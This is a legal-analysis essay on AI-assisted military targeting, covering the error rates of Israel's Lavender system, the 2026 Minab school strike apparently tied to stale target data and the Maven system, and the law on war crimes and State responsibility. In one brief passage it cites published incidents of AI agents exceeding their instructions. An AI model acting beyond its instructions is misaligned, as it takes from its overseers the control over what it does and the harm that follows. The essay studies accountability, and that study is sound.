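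"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military factors. On Wolf's reading, an army must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Most rules of war don't allow this kind of weighing. For example, an army can't defend a deliberate attack on civilian property by saying that sparing it would have had military drawbacks.

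Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could be targeted by mistake. Suppose an army establishes that a factory is a military target, but orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. The care taken in identifying the factory is then useless, because the pilots may bomb the wrong one.

With a system like Lavender, people first decide which groups are lawful targets. A mistake at this stage, such as treating all Hamas employees as fighters, would affect everything the model does. The army then chooses how to identify targets. If analysts working without AI would make fewer mistakes, the army could go back to using them as a precaution, though Wolf sees no inherent reason why a model should be less accurate than people.

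The next choice is what evidence the model uses. A uniform reliably identifies a soldier, but militants in Gaza did not wear one, so a model has to combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to measure how often the combination is wrong, which the officers say the army did. But the error rate also shows how many people further precautions could spare. Halving a rate of 20% would spare 100 people in every 1,000 targets, while halving a rate of 1% would spare five.

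Raising the threshold would also reduce wrong flags, but the army would miss more militants. In Wolf's illustration, 99% of flags are correct at a very strict threshold, but half of the real targets are missed. An army may weigh the missed targets against civilian lives. It is harder to justify lowering the threshold merely because the air force has run out of targets, since this adds the people about whom the evidence is weakest.

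Human reviewers can then reject the model's mistakes, and Wolf calls the share they catch the detection rate. Checking for a male voice can reveal that the model has wrongly marked a woman, but not that it has wrongly marked a civilian man. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such hurried reviews probably result from fatigue, pressure to produce targets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

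At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. Half-hour reviews would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could complete in under three weeks. If those reviews caught half of the 3,700 errors, they would take 1,850 people off the list, one for every ten hours of work. One of the officers defended the quick checks, saying that in war there is no time to examine every junior militant. That argument is reasonable for a man who is about to fire a rocket, but much weaker for a man at home with his family, whom the army reportedly chose to attack there because he was easier to find.

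If the IDF's account is right, analysts already review Lavender's suggestions properly, and the error rate of the strikes differs from Lavender's own. For example, if analysts rejected 80% of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 740 of the remaining 34,040 targets would be wrong, or about 2%. An investigator would therefore want to see how often analysts rejected a suggestion and how long each review took.

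Finally, the army has to find the person. The officers said that a system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a target entered his home, but that several times he wasn't there when the bomb fell. Errors at this stage add to the earlier ones. If 90% of the people on a list are militants and the system locates 90% of targets correctly, only 81% of strikes will hit a militant, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Wolf therefore applies the duty to verify to location software too. He cites the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for another building.

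### When a mistaken attack is a crime

Failure to verify a target isn't a war crime in itself, so a court can convict an individual of attacking civilians only if it also finds the required state of mind. Tribunals have set different thresholds for that state of mind.

General Stanislav Galić commanded Bosnian Serb troops who shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In its 2003 trial judgment, the ICTY held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. Where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecutor had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2006 and increased the sentence from 20 years to life.

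An officer who approved one of Lavender's targets could argue under *Galić* that a 90% chance of being right made it reasonable to believe the target was lawful. The prosecutor could reply that the officer knew there was a one-in-ten risk of killing a civilian and approved the target without a check that would have taken a few minutes. This would be a plausible case of recklessness, especially if the officer knew that the particular flag came from a lowered threshold or a shared phone.

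The Rome Statute is more demanding. Under Article 30, a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many lawyers, like the pre-trial judges in *Bemba*, read this as excluding recklessness. The Statute also defines the crime as "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. Bo cites a 2008 decision in the ICC's *Katanga* case for the view that this requires direct intent, meaning the attacker must be aiming at civilians. An officer who hopes every target is a militant lacks that intent.

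The case is harder when one person approves many targets. An officer who approves 30 in a day, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, has about a 96% chance of approving at least one civilian. A commander who authorises the whole list can be practically certain it contains civilians. A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies Article 30, because the commander knows that civilians will be attacked in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander was aiming at militants and didn't know which targets were civilians. If *Katanga* is right about direct intent, the defence should win. In 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so no court had tested either argument.

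A prosecutor would not need the error rate to prove intent if a court accepted other evidence that commanders meant to kill civilians. In the film *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present testimony from people involved in the bombing and argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Even if a court accepted that argument, a superior's own liability for subordinates' crimes would still depend on the rules of command responsibility.

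### Heller and Bo on human and machine error

Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons starts from the fact that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished, such as those caused when a soldier mistakes a vehicle for a tank or a normally reliable missile goes astray. He thinks an accountability gap caused by machines should worry people only if it is larger than this existing one. He expects it to be smaller, because soldiers are prone to anger and biased judgement, and machines may identify targets more accurately. One of the Israeli officers similarly said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

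Bo replies that nobody has the figures to make this comparison. Armies keep much of the relevant information secret, and there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. The law also requires more than accurately sorting people into categories. A militant who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and many States acknowledge that training a system to recognise this is difficult.

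Bo's second objection is that errors come from people and machines together. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a person approves each target, but its reported mistakes illustrate the point. People chose the training data and lowered the threshold, the model marked the wrong man, and an officer approved the result after 20 seconds, without having to check the model's reasons. Bo cites work on "forced errors", in which the last person in the chain makes a mistake that earlier decisions had made inevitable. Courts may blame that person anyway. In aviation, people continued to blame pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

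This is a good objection to quoting the model's accuracy alone, but it does not fully refute Heller's argument. An army could measure the combined error rate of the model, the analysts and the location software by investigating a random sample of strikes. If that rate were lower than that of soldiers working without AI, fewer civilians would die by mistake in the same number of attacks.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that greater precision in each strike creates the conditions for many more strikes. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. When the list of people to kill at home contained a few dozen names, even a 50% error rate would have produced at most a few dozen mistakes, but a 10% rate on a list of 37,000 produces 3,700.

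Heller's comparison with ordinary accidents is also limited when errors are documented. In his missile example, as Bo quotes it, the soldier escapes responsibility as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". An officer who knows that one flag in ten is wrong doesn't meet that condition. The officer may still lack the intent that the ICC requires, but the mistake is no longer an unforeseen accident.

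### Whether an error rate alone makes an attack indiscriminate

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method which "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", but it sets no maximum error rate. Wolf thinks relying on a model with an extremely high error rate may be indiscriminate if human reviewers don't correct its errors, but gives no number. Bo treats the question as open. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. Any such finding depends heavily on how the army used the system, which the IDF disputes.

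If Gaza had 30,000 militants among its 2.3 million people, an army that picked its targets at random would be wrong almost 99% of the time, and its attacks would plainly be indiscriminate. But doing better than chance can't be enough to make attacks discriminate. A model that was wrong half the time would be about 38 times as likely to pick a militant as random selection, and half of the people it marked would still be civilians.

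Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian. If at least half of a model's flags are wrong, an officer who knows nothing else about a target has no good reason to think the person is a militant, and attacking on the flag alone would be very hard to defend. For error rates below 50%, there is no clear answer, because the Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. A soldier under fire may have to accept more doubt than a planner who can wait a day and check again.

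Arthur Holland Michel's article in Just Security sets a stricter test. Michel argues that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time isn't good enough if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. This is too strict as a condition for using a system at all, since no army could predict all of its soldiers' mistakes either. It is more useful as a requirement to have a procedure for known errors. An army that knows its model confuses militants with relatives who use their phones can require a second source before attacking anyone the model identified by phone. At a 10% error rate, failing to require that check would be stronger evidence of a breach than the rate itself.

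## The Minab school strike and warnings about outdated data

In the Lavender case, Israeli officers described a model whose error rate the army had measured. The strike that destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, apparently resulted from an old entry in an American target database. There is no public estimate of how many such entries were wrong, but anonymous officials say commanders went ahead despite warnings that the data was out of date.

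### The strike and the count of the dead

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during morning classes. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, which was a lawful target. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Within weeks, a preliminary US military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible (Orenstein, *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security, 2026).

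In September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, reported that the strike killed at least 156 people, including about 120 children (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026; Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, went through the victims name by name and recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

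Earlier figures were higher. In March the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, spoke of more than 168 deaths (UN News, 2026), and in April Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, gave at least 175. News agencies differ on the figure from Iranian state media. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as 168 dead in all, but CNN gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars' count is the best documented because it is based on names, and it almost matches the mission's.

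The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the base. It found that the school was hit twice within a short time, and that the second hit struck an upper floor where children had moved. Orenstein counts three missiles and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. Tomahawks fly at roughly the speed of an airliner, so a missile that arrived minutes later was probably already in the air. If so, the later hits resulted from the original decision, and the legal argument is mostly about what the planners did beforehand.

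Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, also asks why Iran had a school beside a military base. Iran has a duty to keep civilians away from military targets where it can. But a breach by Iran would not release the attacker from the duty to check its target, and the school's location matters less because the missiles were aimed at the school itself.

### From the wall of 2016 to the target list

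The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images in Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the base was built between February and September 2016. Orenstein writes that the watchtowers were also gone and that the site now had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

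The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still listed the building as part of the base. According to press accounts of the investigation, an analyst's 2019 note about the site could have prompted a correction, but the analyst entered it in a tool that had no link to the target database, and later reviews left the entry unchanged. In 2026, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reportedly drew up the coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images.

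There were also warnings about Iranian targets in general. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence was severely out of date, then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the mistake.

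The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes these anonymous accounts. A general from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026). One US official told Cohen that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But by early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. Cohen's sources also said CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

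If that is true, it also matters for later strikes. Once the school's entry had proved wrong, anyone relying on the same database had a strong reason to check the other entries. By restricting the findings, CENTCOM would have left individual commanders less well informed about a danger that the institution now understood better.

### The evidence about AI

Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war, according to Newsweek. It reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Officials first said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake at Minab. Marta Bo took the same view in March, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Based on early reporting, Bo thought human error was the key factor. Rona, in *The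 Iranian School Strike*, saw indications that AI had helped designate the school as a target.

Later press reports said that Maven had recommended the site and that investigators blamed over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (The Next Web, June 2026).

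If the DIA's entry was wrong, a system could have processed it as designed and still recommended a school. Palantir could then be right that the software did not malfunction, and the investigators could also be right that officers relied on it too much. Orenstein similarly argues that AI may have "laundered" an old mistake into the list of approved targets by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

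The commanders' liability depends heavily on what appeared on the screen. Bo notes that systems of this kind can flag old data and prompt the user to check it. If Maven displayed a warning and an officer dismissed it, the record of the dismissal would be evidence that the officer knew of a risk. If someone had configured the system so that it did not show warnings from the database, the target may have looked to the officer like any other. In that case the main fault would lie with whoever configured the system, and Bo argues that such a failure would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

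### The defence of honest mistake

Most of the lawyers who have written about Minab think the United States probably broke the law of war. More than 100 American experts took that view in a joint statement published by Just Security. The lawyers disagree much more about whether anyone committed a crime. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) treat the two questions separately, first examining the evidence of a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* and then American accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

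The strike most clearly breached the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, a duty the United States accepts as customary law. Orenstein finds it hard to see how officers met this duty when the building could not move, the data was years old and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Rona agrees, but doubts that the strike also broke the ban on attacking civilian objects, because the attackers apparently believed in good faith that the building belonged to the base. Orenstein thinks whether the strike broke that ban depends on what the building actually was, although a reasonable mistake can reduce or remove the attacker's culpability.

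The good-faith standard is often called the Rendulic rule, after a defendant in the same post-war trial as Field Marshal List. General Lothar Rendulic commanded German troops retreating through northern Norway in 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he ordered the inhabitants evacuated and their homes destroyed. The pursuit never came, and in 1948 the American tribunal thought, with hindsight, that the destruction had been unnecessary. It acquitted him on this charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary from what he knew at the time, though it convicted him of other crimes. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* applies a similar test to targeting, requiring people to choose targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time".

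This defence could work well for an officer who received the school's coordinates in an ordinary target folder, with no sign that the data was old. It is much weaker for a commander who bypassed a warning. Rendulic's judges were willing to excuse a wrong conclusion reached "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", and a commander who sets a warning aside to save time has not considered all the factors.

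The commander could reply that speed was a military factor, since Iran might have moved its forces if the first wave had been smaller or later. The word "feasible" allows for this. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and a naval base can't be moved. If, for example, 1,000 fixed targets had overdue entries and comparing each with a recent image took 15 minutes, 25 analysts could have checked them all in one ten-hour day. A proper review takes longer, but the sports field and the painted walls suggest that even a quick look would have raised doubts about this target.

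### Recklessness and the meaning of "wilfully"

Kumar argues that a failure to take precautions can become a war crime if the people responsible were reckless. The ICRC's study of customary law says war crimes must be committed "wilfully", and interprets this to include intentional and reckless conduct. Kumar also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a court could convict someone who shelled a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. The ICTY took a similar approach in *Galić*.

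The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. On this reading, a commander who ignored ten warnings and hoped no harm would result would be no more guilty of a war crime than one who received no warnings. The disagreement over the word partly reflects different legal traditions. Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020) explains that common-law systems typically treat recklessness as less than intent, while civil-law systems typically treat it as a form of intent. States from both traditions can therefore agree to the same treaty but understand "willfully" differently.

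The narrower reading also has practical arguments in its favor. The second part of the Opinio Juris article argues that recklessness should not be enough for a targeting crime, because of military necessity and the kind of information available in combat. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, finds that international tribunals have accepted recklessness for war crimes, but only in specific, limited conditions. These concerns are serious for a crew that has minutes to identify a building at night, but they have much less force at Minab, where the planners had poor information mainly because nobody had looked for better.

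Even on the wider reading, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular commander consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The reported warnings concerned old intelligence in general, and there is no public evidence that any of them mentioned a school. If, for example, one in 200 outdated entries described a building now in civilian use, a commander who approved 1,000 such targets should expect to hit five civilian buildings, but could be 99.5% sure that any given target was not one of them. A court might not consider 0.5% a substantial risk. It would be easier to call the risk unjustifiable, because an easy check could have removed most of it and a mistake could kill a building full of people.

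In March, Orenstein thought a war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute's standard was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. CNN's report of bypassed warnings doesn't change that assessment, since being warned about old data is not the same as knowing that a particular building is a school. But the report considerably strengthens the case for recklessness, which matters where recklessness is enough for liability.

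Bo goes further than Orenstein. Gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The argument is stronger for accepting a risk than for intent, because an outdated entry fully explains why officers who wanted to destroy a naval base aimed at a school.

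The UN mission also relied on recklessness when it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's reasoning as being that the United States recklessly failed to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have argued its case better. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict.

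The mission itself found that the missiles hit their intended building, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that was not aimed at a specific target. In his earlier article, Rona noted that the charge of indiscriminate attack usually applies when attackers are indifferent to what they strike. That might describe commanders who did not care whether their target list was accurate, but the evidence of their attitude is probably in the unpublished Pentagon findings. Additional Protocol I is narrower still, treating an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm.

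*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and it cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

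### The Kunduz precedent

The United States has dealt with a similar case. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

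According to CENTCOM's April 2016 summary, the crew had taken off without the list. Just before firing, they sent their headquarters the target's coordinates, and nobody there noticed that these matched the hospital's. A sensor operator on board also had doubts and, in a passage quoted by Opinio Juris, wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before the crew declared anyone hostile.

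The military accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It said the strike was not a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". *Mistakes in War* (2024) records that many commentators criticised this conclusion.

If the Pentagon applies the same reasoning to Minab, it could admit that officers failed to verify the target, reprimand some of them and deny that a war crime took place. But the facts of Minab are worse for the decision-makers in two ways. The headquarters staff at Kunduz had only moments to compare the coordinates with the list, whereas the Minab planners were preparing the opening of a war. And if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders in the Minab case chose to bypass the warnings, while the Kunduz staff overlooked a match. Both differences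 matter under the wider reading of "wilfully", but under the American reading neither makes the mistake a war crime.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and Azmat Khan of Columbia University argue that many such mistakes result from systemic failures that the military could identify and predict, rather than from isolated accidents. Kumar writes that they also find evidence that international law would treat these failures as war crimes. The history of outdated targeting data supports their first claim. The planners of the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing reportedly relied on an old map, so the risk was well known long before Minab. Whether such failures are crimes is more doubtful. A history of similar failures can show that an institution should have fixed its database, but a prosecutor still has to find a person who knew of the danger and could have acted on it.

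### What was on file and who knew it

The American government had, or could easily have obtained, enough information to know that the building was a school. That doesn't prove that any officer who approved the strike knew. The table lists the reported information and what it could prove about individuals.

| Information | Where it was | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| The wall, entrances and sports field | Satellite images | That a careful check would have revealed the school |
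| The analyst's 2019 note | A tool with no link to the target database | What the analyst knew, and anyone else who read it |
| The DIA's old entry | The target database | That officers using it may honestly have believed the building was part of the base |
| Warnings about outdated intelligence | Databases used for targeting | That commanders who bypassed them knew of a general risk |

A prosecutor can't combine what different people knew into one guilty mind. If the analyst knew about the building and a commander knew that the database was unreliable, neither of them necessarily knew that the United States was about to bomb a school. Courts face a similar problem when knowledge is spread across a company. The law of State responsibility avoids this problem because it attributes both the analyst's and the commander's conduct to the United States. If the United States breached its duty to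 verify targets, it would owe reparation even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

The officers who turned the old entry into coordinates are the easiest to accuse of negligence but among the hardest to accuse of a war crime. They may have seen no warning. Orenstein thinks the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a civilian building. The charge fits the reported facts well, but it would treat the deaths of more than 150 people as a failure to do one's job properly, and it applies only to uniformed personnel.

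The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings face a greater risk of liability. Orenstein doubts that command responsibility under the Rome Statute applies unless commanders were specifically warned about the school. But the test Orenstein describes, knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, is the Statute's test for civilian superiors. The "should have known" test for military commanders is easier to meet. The greater obstacle is that, like the soldier in Heller's tank example, officers who honestly believed the building was part of the base may have committed no crime for their commanders to prevent or punish. A prosecutor would do better to charge the commanders over their own reckless decision, in a court that accepts recklessness as a basis for guilt.

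The people who set the policy might also be responsible. Kumar cites ProPublica's finding that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90% of its teams for reducing civilian harm. Rona thinks policymakers who knew or should have known that such policies would lead to fatal violations may be easier to prosecute than the people who launched the missiles. But Hegseth's remarks about "stupid" rules of engagement would not be enough. A prosecutor would need to show that the cuts contributed to this strike, for example by removing staff who would otherwise have reviewed the target.

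No court seems likely to hear any of these cases soon. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Some other countries could try Americans who travel there. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act also applies, because it incorporates Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations. That article requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. There is no time limit for prosecuting war crimes that cause death, so a later administration could bring charges.

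The weak point in Rona's argument is that Article 27 doesn't mention schools. Rona thinks a school, especially in an Islamic republic, could count as a building dedicated to one of the listed purposes. But Article 56 of the same regulations does mention education, which suggests the drafters left it out of Article 27 deliberately. An American court would probably hesitate to read a criminal statute broadly when it can carry the death penalty.

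Any prosecution would depend on records showing who saw which warning, when, and what they did next. Cohen quotes President Trump as saying he doesn't think "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there". But if the targeting software logged warnings and approvals, investigators could at least establish who went ahead after a warning appeared, even if they may never learn what the officers were thinking.

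## What a State should have known, from Corfu Channel to Iran Air 655

If Iran brought a claim against the United States over Minab, it would have to show that the attack was attributable to the United States and breached an obligation the United States owed. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out these two requirements. Iran would not have to identify the commander who bypassed a warning.

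### When fault matters

The Commission's commentary gives examples of how the importance of a state of mind depends on the obligation. Killing breaches the ban on genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a group. By contrast, a State that has promised in a treaty to enact a certain law breaches the treaty if it doesn't, even if the failure harms nobody.

The duty to verify targets lies between these examples. A court would compare what the officers did with what was feasible, and could find a breach without deciding that any of them was reckless. In *AI, international law, and the Minab test* (JusticeInfo, 2026), Louis Perez therefore concludes that the United States is responsible for the Minab strike, although he thinks it was not a war crime.

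A State also can't use its own law as an excuse. If a model passed every test in an army's regulations but its use still breached the law of war, the State would be responsible. The State also can't avoid responsibility by having its intelligence agency and military command blame each other, because international law treats the State as a single legal person.

It is less clear whether the knowledge of different agencies can be added together. The commentary refers to the knowledge of "relevant State organs or agents" but doesn't define which ones are relevant. If an analyst in one agency knows that a building is a school and the planners in another don't, the State could argue that the analyst had no part in the attack. This matters little for the duty to verify targets, since the planners could have asked, but it matters more for obligations that require actual knowledge, like the one Albania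 breached in 1946.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, killing 44 people. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Albania had laid the mines, had helped Yugoslav ships lay them, or had at least known about them. Britain offered almost no evidence for the first claim. For the second, it called a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen sailors loading mines onto two ships, but the judges thought such a grave accusation needed more certain proof. They never established who laid the mines.

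The case therefore depended on whether Albania had known. The judges held that a State's control of its territory doesn't prove that it knew, or ought to have known, about every unlawful act there, and doesn't shift the burden of proof. But this control makes it hard for the victim to gather evidence. Britain, for example, violated Albanian sovereignty when it swept the channel for mines three weeks later without Albania's consent. The judges therefore allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no reasonable doubt.

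In Corfu Channel, a good deal of evidence suggested that Albania would have noticed the mines being laid. Albania watched the strait closely. Its guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts tested the lookouts' view by sending a blacked-out motor ship past one of the posts on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it.

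Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. It protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The authorities had also had time to warn the British ships, which a lookout had reported almost two hours before the first explosion, so Albania owed compensation.

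The Corfu Channel judgment rested on Albania's actual knowledge of the mines, because the duty it applied forbids a State to "knowingly" let others use its territory to violate the rights of other States. But the judges named no official who had known of the mines, and inferred the government's knowledge largely from what its lookouts must have seen. A claimant could argue that an intelligence analyst's knowledge should count as the State's in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because the lookouts had orders to report what they saw, whereas an analyst may enter a note in a tool that no planner uses.

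### Srebrenica and the duty to prevent

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and Serbia later replaced it as the respondent. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), usually called the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered three ways Serbia might be responsible.

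The judges rejected the first two claims. The killings were not Serbia's own conduct, because its authorities had neither ordered them nor had effective control over the operations. Serbia was not an accomplice either, even though the killers had used resources it supplied. An accomplice has to know that genocide is under way or about to happen, and there was no conclusive proof that anyone had told the authorities in Belgrade about the decision to kill the men.

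Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide. That duty arises when a State learns, "or should normally have learned", of a serious risk. The State must then use all means reasonably available, but it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends partly on its influence over the people who might commit the crime. Serbia had close military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serbs, and it could hardly have been unaware of the risk once their forces had decided to take Srebrenica. On 14 July, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator expressed serious concern to President Slobodan Milošević. Serbia did not show that it had done anything to prevent the massacre.

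Serbia could not have defended itself by proving that its efforts to prevent the genocide would have failed, but whether they would have failed did matter for compensation. The judges could not say with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had tried, so they declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no money.

The judges said they were not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent harm. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, however, the Court applied a similar standard of due diligence to the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. It called the standard stringent and said its requirements vary with a State's capabilities. It also expected States to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess how likely and how serious the harm is.

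If the same approach applied to AI models, a State would gain nothing by refusing to test them, because the refusal would show a lack of due diligence. The advisory opinion isn't binding, though. It also concerned climate change, on which governments had received detailed scientific reports for decades, whereas a targeting model may be a few months old and secret. Still, testing a model on a few thousand cases is much easier than modelling the climate, and often only the State that owns the model can test it.

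A State can also learn from others' mistakes. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that once incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, similar harm falls within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". They are writing about civil liability, but the same reasoning can apply to "should normally have learned". After the press reports about Minab, an army that connects a model to an old target database can hardly claim that nobody could have expected outdated entries.

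### The cruiser and the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, which combined radar, computers and missiles and was then the most sophisticated naval air-defence system in the world.

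Samuel Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, describes a series of small mistakes. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule in the dark control room but missed the flight, which was 27 minutes late. The computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending, which was true of the American jet. The cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

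The commander of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had concluded that the aircraft was civilian. He assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information than he did and didn't pass on his assessment.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data had been accurate. He found no culpable conduct by the crew and placed most of the blame on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. But he recommended work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. If Cox's account is right, the design deserves more of the blame than Crowe gave it, because it allowed one number to refer to two different aircraft within a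 few minutes.

Whether the crew or the design was at fault makes little difference to the responsibility of the United States, since the Navy chose both. Rogers had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, but that does not affect attribution. The harder issue was whether the United States had breached an obligation. It argued that the crew had reasonably believed they were under attack. That belief was irrelevant if the rule against shooting down civilian aircraft makes no exception for mistakes. But if self-defence covers a reasonable mistake, the case would have depended on whether the crew should have noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

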